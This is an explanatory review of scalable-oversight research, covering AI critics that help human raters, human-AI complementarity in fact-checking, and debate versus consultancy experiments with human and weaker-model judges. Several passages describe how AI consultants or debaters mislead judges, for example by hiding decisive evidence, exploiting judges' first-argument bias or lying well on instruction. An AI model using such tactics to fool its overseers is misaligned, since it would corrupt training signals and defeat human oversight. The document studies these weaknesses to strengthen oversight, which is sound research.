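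Another ten people answered the same questions by searching the web, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 people in the main experiment. The group was very small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, so this only hints that seeing the answer first may do harm. But it does show that some non-experts could find the right answers to most of these questions without GPT-4's help.

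Recchia and colleagues tested two simple forms of help on questions with two options, and they write that their null results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight more broadly. They didn't test debates with several turns, and the bias could be weaker among expert judges. The help was also mediocre. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, specialists thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The second experiment had enough participants to reliably detect an improvement of about eight percentage points, but could easily have missed a smaller one.

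The baseline in these experiments is "open" consultancy, in which the AI system picks the answer it argues for. It is harder to beat than the usual consultancy baseline, because a judge who simply believes the system scores 75% instead of 50%. Recchia and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy from a frontier model.

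Research outside AI safety has found similar results. Recchia and colleagues summarise a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, although the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Teams tended to lose accuracy when making decisions and to gain when creating content. They usually outperformed both partners when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Scalable oversight mostly involves decisions, and cases where the AI is better, which are the two conditions in which teams did badly.

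### Assistants that point out flaws

An assistant can also help by criticising an answer instead of supplying one, so the overseer only has to check specific complaints. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a model to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Human labellers then listed as many flaws as they could find in a summary, with or without eight criticisms from the model.

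Labellers with the suggestions found about 50% more flaws. To check that these flaws were real, the researchers had some labellers write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Other labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% of the time without it. The writers of the misleading summaries considered 71% of the criticisms valid when labellers had assistance and 73% when they didn't. The assistant therefore helped labellers find more real flaws with hardly any increase in the share of false alarms. But labellers with assistance still missed more than half of the hidden flaws, even though they could read the texts for as long as they wanted.

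Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. This is encouraging, because an assistant has to keep up with the system it helps to oversee. Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could recognise flawed answers with how well they could explain the flaws to a person, and found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as models grew. Even the large models seemed to have relevant knowledge that did not appear in their criticisms.

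*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to computer code with CriticGPT, a model OpenAI built on GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing AI critic sometimes missed it. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT by reinforcement learning to write critiques that would rank highly. Planting the bugs made ranking easier, because a contractor who knew where the bug was could see whether a critique had caught it.

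CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's output for training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they sometimes did not know the software libraries involved. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

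The models also raised far more false alarms than the human reviewers, reporting bugs that didn't exist and complaining about trivial matters. CriticGPT did this less than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still call the rate "quite high". Critiques with more claims catch more bugs but also contain more false claims, and the researchers could shift the balance by choosing longer or shorter critiques from 28 candidates. They did not know which balance would be best for training a model.

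Teams of one person and CriticGPT gave different results depending on the comparison:

| | Compared with a person alone | Compared with CriticGPT alone |
|---|---|---|
| Serious problems covered | Substantially more | About the same |
| False alarms and trivial complaints | More | Fewer |

In the teams, the person started with CriticGPT's critique already filled in. People often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they contributed mostly by filtering out false alarms rather than finding bugs it had missed. This filtering is useful, and for a given number of false alarms, the teams' critiques covered more problems than those of any version of the model alone. But it depends on whether the person can tell real bugs from imaginary ones, and the code in these tests was short.

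OpenAI also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When it flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that a problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The two figures describe different sets of answers, because the first covers only those CriticGPT had flagged, and a plausible critique may also have swayed some reviewers. The comparison still suggests that the training data contained errors that a second human rater would usually miss.

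McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether training on ratings made with a critic's help produces a better coding model, because the test would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training, but acknowledged that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own.

### Combining human and AI ratings

People and AI systems can also rate the same work separately, without the person seeing the AI's verdict. This is useful if they make different mistakes and there is some way to tell whose answer to use. Researchers call the possible gain human-AI complementarity. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied it in *Human-AI Complementarity* by having people and an AI rater check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models.

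The AI rater, which searched the web, was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a human majority vote. The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between runs as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or lower, the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time and the human vote 71.3%. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI rater for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain was small because the human vote was used for only about one in seven sentences.

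Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of assisting people, with special attention to these difficult sentences. When people saw the AI rater's reasoning and verdict, they did better where it was right but significantly worse where it was wrong, so the overall gain was not significant. Only showing people the search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, significantly raised overall accuracy. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences that the AI rater got right and did not fall on those it got wrong. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when it used votes from people who had this evidence.

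In a later round, the same pool of raters had become better at fact-checking, reaching 82.7% accuracy without assistance. Showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI rater's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Dividing the work between the AI rater and unassisted people by confidence still helped, giving 90.3% accuracy.

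Dividing work this way reverses deferring when unsure, because the person takes over when the AI is unsure. It has a similar limit, in that the gain depends on people judging some sentences better than the AI does and on the AI having low confidence in its ratings of those sentences. An AI rater that was confidently wrong would never pass on the sentences that most needed a human check.

Shi and colleagues looked for the same effect in 2026 on tasks closer to AI safety and found a large potential gain in accuracy that their methods could not achieve. Their unassisted groups of three were nearly as accurate as Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet, scoring 62.5% to Sonnet's 65.3%. But the people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so always knowing whom to trust would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. People's errors also overlapped less with either model's errors than Sonnet's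 and Gemini's did with each other, so a human rater added more new information than a second AI rater would have.

AI assistance reduced that advantage. In one version, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's, because raters did better on questions the AI got right but worse on those it got wrong. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, the share that raters answered correctly fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With Gemini's help, the corresponding fall was from 36.2% to 21.8%.

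In one task, raters judged whether an AI agent's plan was safe. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy was 89.7% without help, 81.2% with help from Sonnet, and 84.9% with help from Gemini. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparisons between assisted and unassisted raters are observational, so they do not establish that the assistance caused the difference.

The two forms of help may have left people too little to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. Sonnet's list sometimes ranked the right answer below a wrong first choice. Raters could not see the ranking, but on a set of questions about detecting lies, those who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time. Shi and colleagues propose showing evidence without a verdict, as Jain and colleagues did, or asking people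 to commit to a judgement before seeing any advice. They recommend testing both on the AI's confident but wrong answers.

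## Debate and consultancy with human judges

An overseer working with a single assistant has nobody to point out the assistant's mistakes. Debate adds an opponent who benefits from pointing them out. The theorems about debate assume ideal players, while experiments with people measure whether real judges are right more often after a debate.

### The standard experiment and its baseline

In the usual experiment, the debaters can read a short story that the judge cannot see. The questions come from QuALITY, the dataset that Bowman and colleagues also used. The experimenters keep only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and assign one to each debater. The debaters write short arguments over several rounds, supported by verified quotations from the story. The judge then chooses an answer and says how confident they are.

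Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced this hidden-text design in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They chose science fiction stories so that general knowledge would not reveal the answers. In 91% of their debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

They also introduced the consultancy baseline, in which a single expert defends an answer chosen by coin toss. The judge can question this consultant, who may write and quote twice as much per round as each debater, so the judge sees as much material as in a debate.

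Choosing the consultant's side by coin toss makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. Suppose an AI system answers 90% of a set of questions correctly. A judge who accepts its answers scores 90%. If a coin toss decides which answer the system argues for, a judge who always accepts that answer scores 50%. A debate protocol that brings the judge to 80% would then look 30 points better than consultancy, although the judge would have scored higher by asking the system for its answers.

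Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF and acknowledged that an ordinary RLHF model may be right more than half the time. The baseline is still useful because the 90% in the example depends on the system trying to answer correctly, and an overseer may not know whether it is. Beating assigned consultancy is therefore evidence that debate protects judges against a deceptive expert. To learn whether debate improves on normal use of a model, researchers need a comparison such as open consultancy, where the system picks its own answer.

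### Debates between people

Two experiments that predate the hidden-text design found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reported the first in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers, with up to three quotations per argument, and paid them a bonus when a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 online workers who had the whole story but only 90 seconds to use it. Judges who saw the quotations did better than those who had only the story, but adding the arguments to the quotations brought no further improvement.

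The writers in that experiment had not answered each other's arguments, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The 16 judges had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. Judges who saw the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. Those who also read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Two reviewers gave the arguments an average score above 7 out of 10, so the arguments were not obviously bad. Because the judges could consult the story, reading the arguments may have left them less time to find the answer themselves.

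Michael and colleagues hid the story from judges and used more skilled debaters. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Judges could ask questions and chose when to stop. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who assigned it 80% would score −0.32 before the deduction, and one who assigned it 50% would score −1. The logarithm rewards honest probabilities, and the deduction discourages judges from prolonging a debate until they have seen most of the story.

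Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The researchers estimated that even perfect judging would reach only about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers.

The judges' mistakes suggest that debate helped because an opponent has a reason to produce evidence that a dishonest consultant would hide. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the consultant hid the decisive evidence and the judge failed to draw it out. In the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed useful evidence in 46% of cases, and the judge had stopped too early, after one round or just after changing their mind, in 33%.

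The ten-point advantage is modest evidence, because it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04) and the researchers added consultancy partway through the project, while the group of participants was changing. The advantage also disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, with judges scoring 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at deception, and judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

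### Debaters chosen for persuasiveness

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made model debaters more persuasive by having them write up to 16 versions of their argument for each turn. Another model, which had not read the story, picked the version most likely to convince a judge. This "best-of-16" method produces some of the effect of training a model to win, without changing the model.

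The debates had three rounds. After a training phase, the researchers kept 21 of 30 human judges based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions, not on their accuracy. These judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions in the final test. The researchers also used models as judges.

| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments or text | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
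| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Full access to the text | At least 89% | 92.5% |

With 60% as the floor, the human judges' PGR was 0.70 if the ceiling is 100% and 0.97 if it is 89%. The model judges' PGR was about 0.6. The model judges' low consultancy score reflects the judge as much as the method. Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study, said in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the model judge was far too easy to exploit and believed the consultant about 90% of the time. For example, a judge who believes 94% of honest consultants and 86% of dishonest ones scores 54%.

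The human comparison is less open to this objection, because people resisted consultants better and debate still gave them a ten-point advantage. Their confidence also helped predict whether they were right. In the non-interactive debates, they made 65% of their judgments with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. Letting judges question the debaters did not raise accuracy.

Model judges also reached the right answer more often when debaters were more persuasive, but less often when consultants were. Human judges, too, were less accurate when weaker models debated. In two-thirds of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer used the evidence poorly, so better debaters could still raise accuracy.

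Much of the benefit came from the quotations. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Khan and colleagues compared debates containing only quotations, only arguments, or both. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone and lowest with arguments alone. This agrees with the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, where quotations helped and arguments did not. An opponent is still needed, since a consultant can choose misleading quotations. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

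Khan and colleagues expect debates to be useful only if they include evidence that the judge can verify. Without it, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is correct, and a judge who had never read the real story could not tell that it was invented.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges of hidden stories start with no opinion, but people often have opinions about the questions that AI systems answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Judges were 4–10% more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Debate improved accuracy by up to 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs, on the COVID-19 claims, and by 4.7% for sceptical judges. If people who already lean towards the truth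 gain more, debate can raise average accuracy while leaving the two groups further apart.

The study also tried AI judges, which scored 69.8% by default and 78.5% when told to adopt human-like personas. The human judges scored 70.1%.

The largest recent experiment used less familiar topics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by María Victoria Carro and colleagues, appeared in October 2026 and analysed the decisions of 507 people. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements on ten scientific and technological subjects, such as nuclear fusion and black holes. In a pair about supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned it, and the false one was that the government had funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flight was not viable.

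Participants first said what they believed about the subject in general, for instance whether supersonic aircraft exist. They then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The experiment used no hidden text and no tool for verifying quotations. In the debate on supersonic flight, one side said that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The researchers had told participants not to look anything up, so they had to decide which account was more plausible.

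| | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Correct general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Wrong general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| **Consultancy** | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Correct general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Wrong general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

In the debate group, 19 people changed from the wrong statement to the right one and only 4 changed the other way, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group, 16 people moved towards the truth and 18 away from it. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% without making them more accurate. Debate raised average confidence from 58% to 68%.

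The debate group began ten points lower, which complicates the comparison. This was partly because it had a larger share of people with wrong general beliefs. Those people also began with much lower accuracy than their counterparts in the consultancy group. A group that starts well below 50% on two-option questions can improve just by becoming less sure of its mistakes. Debate's final score was 8.9 points higher, but with groups of this size the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points either way. The pattern of changed minds favours debate more clearly than the final scores do.

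### How useful a 57.6% judge would be

A judge who is right 57.6% of the time would mislabel more than four in ten pairs of answers. With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, so the final score is not clearly better than chance. Debate closed 28% of the gap between the starting accuracy and 100%, or 15% of the gap between chance (50%) and 100%.

Training can sometimes work with noisy labels if the errors are random and there are enough labels. The judges' errors were not entirely random, since judges with wrong general beliefs still chose the false statement more often than the true one after the debate. A model rewarded by such judges could learn to agree with their misconceptions.

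Discarding uncertain judgments helped less in Carro and colleagues' study than it had for Khan's judges. Carro and colleagues combined the people who judged debates alone with those who later discussed them in groups, and 61.3% of their judgments after the debate were right. Keeping only judgments with at least 85% confidence would have raised this to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of judgments were that confident.

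The researchers also tested whether the benefit of a debate carried over to another question on the same subject. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the related question afterwards, which was not significantly better than chance.

The large gap from Khan's 88% probably has several causes, which the experiments do not separate. Khan's judges had practised for weeks, saw verified quotations and had no prior opinion to overcome. Carro's participants each judged a single debate, on a subject that about half of them had misunderstood. Carro's conditions are closer to a factual dispute where the overseer cannot easily check the sources.

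### Panels of judges

Combining several judges produced the highest human accuracy in Carro's study. After collecting individual judgments, the researchers put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. Under a simple majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The groups never met, so the result shows what voting could have achieved with those judgments.

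Voting works much better when the individual judges are already good. If three judges are each right 58% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 62% of the time. If each is right 88% of the time, the majority is right about 96% of the time. Khan and colleagues found a similar improvement in debates, where weighting human judges' votes by confidence raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. A panel of judges who are each right 58% of the time would need about a hundred independent members to reach 95%. Real judges who read the same debate are not independent, because a misleading argument can fool many of them at once.

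Discussing the question after the debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In one of Carro's experiments, groups of two to four people talked in an online chat for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In another, each person discussed the question with two AI models. The people's accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

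Discussion had more effect on panels made up only of AI judges, raising accuracy in some and lowering it in others. The researchers told some of these judges to begin with a false general belief and others with a true one. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In three-copy panels that were free to disagree, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. These judges also had different personas, so the improvement could have come from either the variety of models or the variety of personas.

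### Model judges of the same debates

The individual AI judges in Carro's study were less capable than the debaters on standard benchmarks, but knew far more about the subjects than the human participants. Without an instruction to hold any particular belief, they performed as follows:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
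| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 was statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.044). The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was just short of significant (p = 0.068). Consultancy also reduced Sonnet's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so reading persuasive text may have hurt its accuracy with or without an opposing debater. Judges that start near 90% accuracy have little room to improve and can easily get worse. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, as it did in Khan's experiment. This fits their reading of a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, in which debate helped model judges little when no text was hidden from them.

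Smaller models had a simpler weakness, a bias toward whichever argument came first. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side's argument came first, and 42.4% of the time when it came second. A debater that could choose the speaking order could win over such a judge without a better argument.

### Whether equally persuasive opponents cancel out

Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions. This is a direct problem for consultancy, where nobody argues against the AI. In a debate, both sides have this skill, and the hope is that each will expose the other's tricks. When asked in his talk whether debate would teach models to manipulate people, Michael said that overseers would have to rely on the other debater to point out manipulation, along with rules against arguing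 in bad faith.

For debate to work, a debater must be more convincing when it defends the truth than when it defends a falsehood. If two debaters were equally convincing whatever they defended, the judge would be right only half the time on unfamiliar questions. Where the judge already had an opinion, that opinion might decide the result.

Khan and colleagues measured this advantage with Elo ratings, which chess players use to express relative skill. They gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. If the first is higher by d points, then when the debater argues against a copy of itself, the chance that the judge picks the right answer is

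1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When the true side's advantage, d, is 0, the judge has a 50% chance of choosing the true side, however persuasive the debater is. The chance rises to 76% when d is 200 and about 88% when d is 350. In a tournament of 20 model debaters, this advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive overall, so the judge became more accurate even though both sides had improved.

That result comes from debates about stories with verified quotations, where the true side usually has better evidence. An opponent can also fail to neutralise an appeal to the judge's biases, as often happened in the cognitive-bias experiment described earlier.

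The advantage may also partly reflect how developers train models. Khan and colleagues note that their debaters had been through RLHF, which encourages honesty, and that debate might work less well with deceptive models. GPT-4's clumsy lies in the 2023 experiment raise the same concern, since they gave the true side an advantage that a better liar would remove. Human debaters lied more skilfully and debate still worked, but Michael and colleagues caution that there may be stronger dishonest strategies their debaters never found.

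## Debate and consultancy with weaker AI models as judges

A person needs several minutes to judge a debate, so experiments with human judges are small. Researchers can collect far more verdicts by using weaker AI models as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. Model judges also give researchers more control over the capability gap, because the same debate can be shown to judges of different strengths. Researchers don't have to create the gap by hiding a text from the judge, since a small model is already worse than a large one at subjects such as mathematics.

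The drawback of using small models in place of human judges is that the two have different weaknesses. A person who cannot follow a proof may still notice that a debater has avoided a question, whereas a small model may know the relevant theorem but get a simple sum wrong. Experiments with model judges are direct evidence about RLAIF, where a model does the rating, but weaker evidence about human overseers. They cannot show whether a person could follow the arguments of a system far more capable than any human.

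### Comparing debate with a judge working alone

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran the first broad test with model judges ("LLM" stands for large language model). Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. Each of the nine tasks had 128 questions with two possible answers. Three tasks hid an article from the judge, as in the experiments with human judges. Five hid nothing and covered general knowledge, school mathematics, formal logic, graduate-level science and questions designed to tempt models into false answers. The ninth had questions with images.

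Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was assigned an answer to argue for, but this version of consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. Kenton and colleagues therefore also had each judge answer the questions without help.

The second comparison, with the judge's unaided accuracy, matters more because an overseer can already get that accuracy without any protocol. Suppose a judge scores 70% alone, 60% after consultancy and 70% after debate. Debate would beat consultancy by ten points, but only because consultancy made the judge less accurate, not because debate improved on the judge's unaided answers.

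On the five text tasks where nothing was hidden, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the two middle rows. They think Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no capability gap. The results for the other two judges suggest a small benefit or none. Debate also made no significant difference on the questions with images.

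When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma. This is a less demanding test of debate, since a judge working alone had to guess what the article said. All four judges did better when they could read the article than with debate, so the debates passed on only part of the useful information.

Stronger debaters made the judge slightly more accurate overall, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found with stories hidden from the judge, and there was no clear trend on tasks where the judge could see everything. Letting debaters pick the most persuasive of four drafts did not help noticeably. Asking judges to reason step by step either made no difference or lowered their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's own reasoning may displace better reasoning in the transcript. They also suspect that developers train models mainly to answer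 questions directly. This would put debate at a disadvantage, which special training for judges might remove.

### When the system chooses its own answer

Kenton and colleagues also estimated the results if the system chose which answer to defend. To do this, they used the sessions in which it happened to defend the answer it would have given anyway. It chose the right answer on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of questions with images.

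In open consultancy, where the system argues unopposed, judges were about as convinced when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, where a second copy of the model defends the other answer, judges accepted right answers somewhat less often but rejected wrong ones much more often. However, overall accuracy was higher with open consultancy on tasks where an article was hidden from the judge. On the other tasks, the two methods were about equally accurate with the strongest judge, and open consultancy was more accurate with weaker ones.

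An invented example shows why the less accurate method could still be the better one for training. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 84 are right:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who accepts everything | 84 of 84 | 0 of 16 | 84 |
| Judge who hears an opponent | 72 of 84 | 8 of 16 | 80 |

The first judge is more accurate, but it gives the same verdict every time, so the system has no incentive to give right answers. The second judge provides that incentive because it rewards 86% of right answers and only 50% of wrong ones.

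Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) base their approach on this problem in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a choice of answers to school mathematics problems, it argued for the right one more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore be more accurate than most real protocols, even though it involves no oversight. Its accuracy comes from the model's honesty and would disappear if a later model were dishonest.

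Their alternative is to score a protocol by the advantage it gives to honesty. They call this the agent score difference (ASD):

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the system has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the system has argued for that one. These come from two separate sessions, so they need not add up to 1. If the difference is positive, the system earns more by telling the truth. With natural logarithms, the calculation works as follows:

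| Protocol | p(true) | p(false) | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTrust | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| One system, usually believed | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| Debate between identical systems | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 |

In the debate row, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the system argues, because its opponent argues the other side. A judge who assigns 80% probability to the true answer must assign 20% to the false one, so in this kind of debate the score rises and falls with the judge's accuracy. In consultancy the score does not rise and fall with accuracy in this way, and researchers no longer have to guess how often a future system would choose to argue for the truth.

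Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the score on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some of the systems being judged had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate gave honesty the largest advantage. Consultancy, in which the judge could question the system, did worse than having the judge decide alone and reward whichever system agreed with it. A single argument without questions did better than consultancy, so questioning the system seems to have made this judge easier to mislead.

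Results from one small judge on 100 easy problems can't rank the protocols in general. The method also depends on models that lie well when researchers tell them to. If a model lies badly, p(false) comes out too low and the protocol looks safer than it is.

### A proposer and a critic

More recent experiments compare debate with open consultancy from the start. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem, and a second copy of the model, the critic, examines it and decides whether to agree. The two can then respond to each other, and a weaker model that sees the whole problem judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

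The May paper covered competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of logic puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026), by the same researchers, added olympiad-level mathematics. The judge was sometimes much weaker than the model it judged. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the logic puzzles on its own, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

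The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. An F1 score for accepted solutions combines the share of accepted solutions that are right with the share of right solutions that the judge accepts. A second F1 score does the same for rejected solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Macro-F1 penalises judges that nearly always give the same verdict. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts all of them is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

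These are the scores for six of the eight combinations of task, debater and judge:

| Task | Debater / judge | Full debate | One critique | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
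| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |

Qwen and gpt-oss are families of downloadable models from Alibaba and OpenAI, and the last number in each model's name gives its size in billions of parameters. The table omits two combinations that paired Qwen3.5-35B with a very small judge, Qwen3-4B. Debate did not significantly benefit that judge in code or mathematics.

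Debate was significantly better than consultancy in five of the eight combinations. The last column gives a stricter comparison, with a judge that sees the solution but no argument for it. By that standard, the gpt-oss judge gained nothing from debate in either subject. In mathematics, consultancy lowered its score from 0.750 to 0.682, and debate only restored it to its original level. About two-thirds of debate's lead over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair in mathematics also came from consultancy lowering the judge's score. On the logic puzzles, and for the larger Qwen pair in code, debate scored far higher than both consultancy and the solution alone.

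Where debate helped in the May experiments, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The share of right solutions they rejected hardly changed. The critic could point to specific evidence, such as an input that made a program fail. For training, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones, because a model rewarded for wrong solutions learns to produce more of them.

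### Why further rounds added nothing

Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement did as well as those who read a full debate. In the combinations where debate helped in May, the two versions led to the same verdict 94–99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues had found that one round worked as well as three, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found that the number of turns had no significant effect.

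This result does not fit well with the theory of debate, in which additional turns allow a limited judge to settle harder problems. The problems may have been too simple to need additional turns, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest for their own experiment. Another likely reason is that the debaters wrote free-form arguments. In the theoretical protocols, a debater must split a claim into parts and commit to an answer for each one, so every turn narrows the dispute. A debater writing ordinary prose can repeat an earlier point or change the subject. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this looser kind of debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

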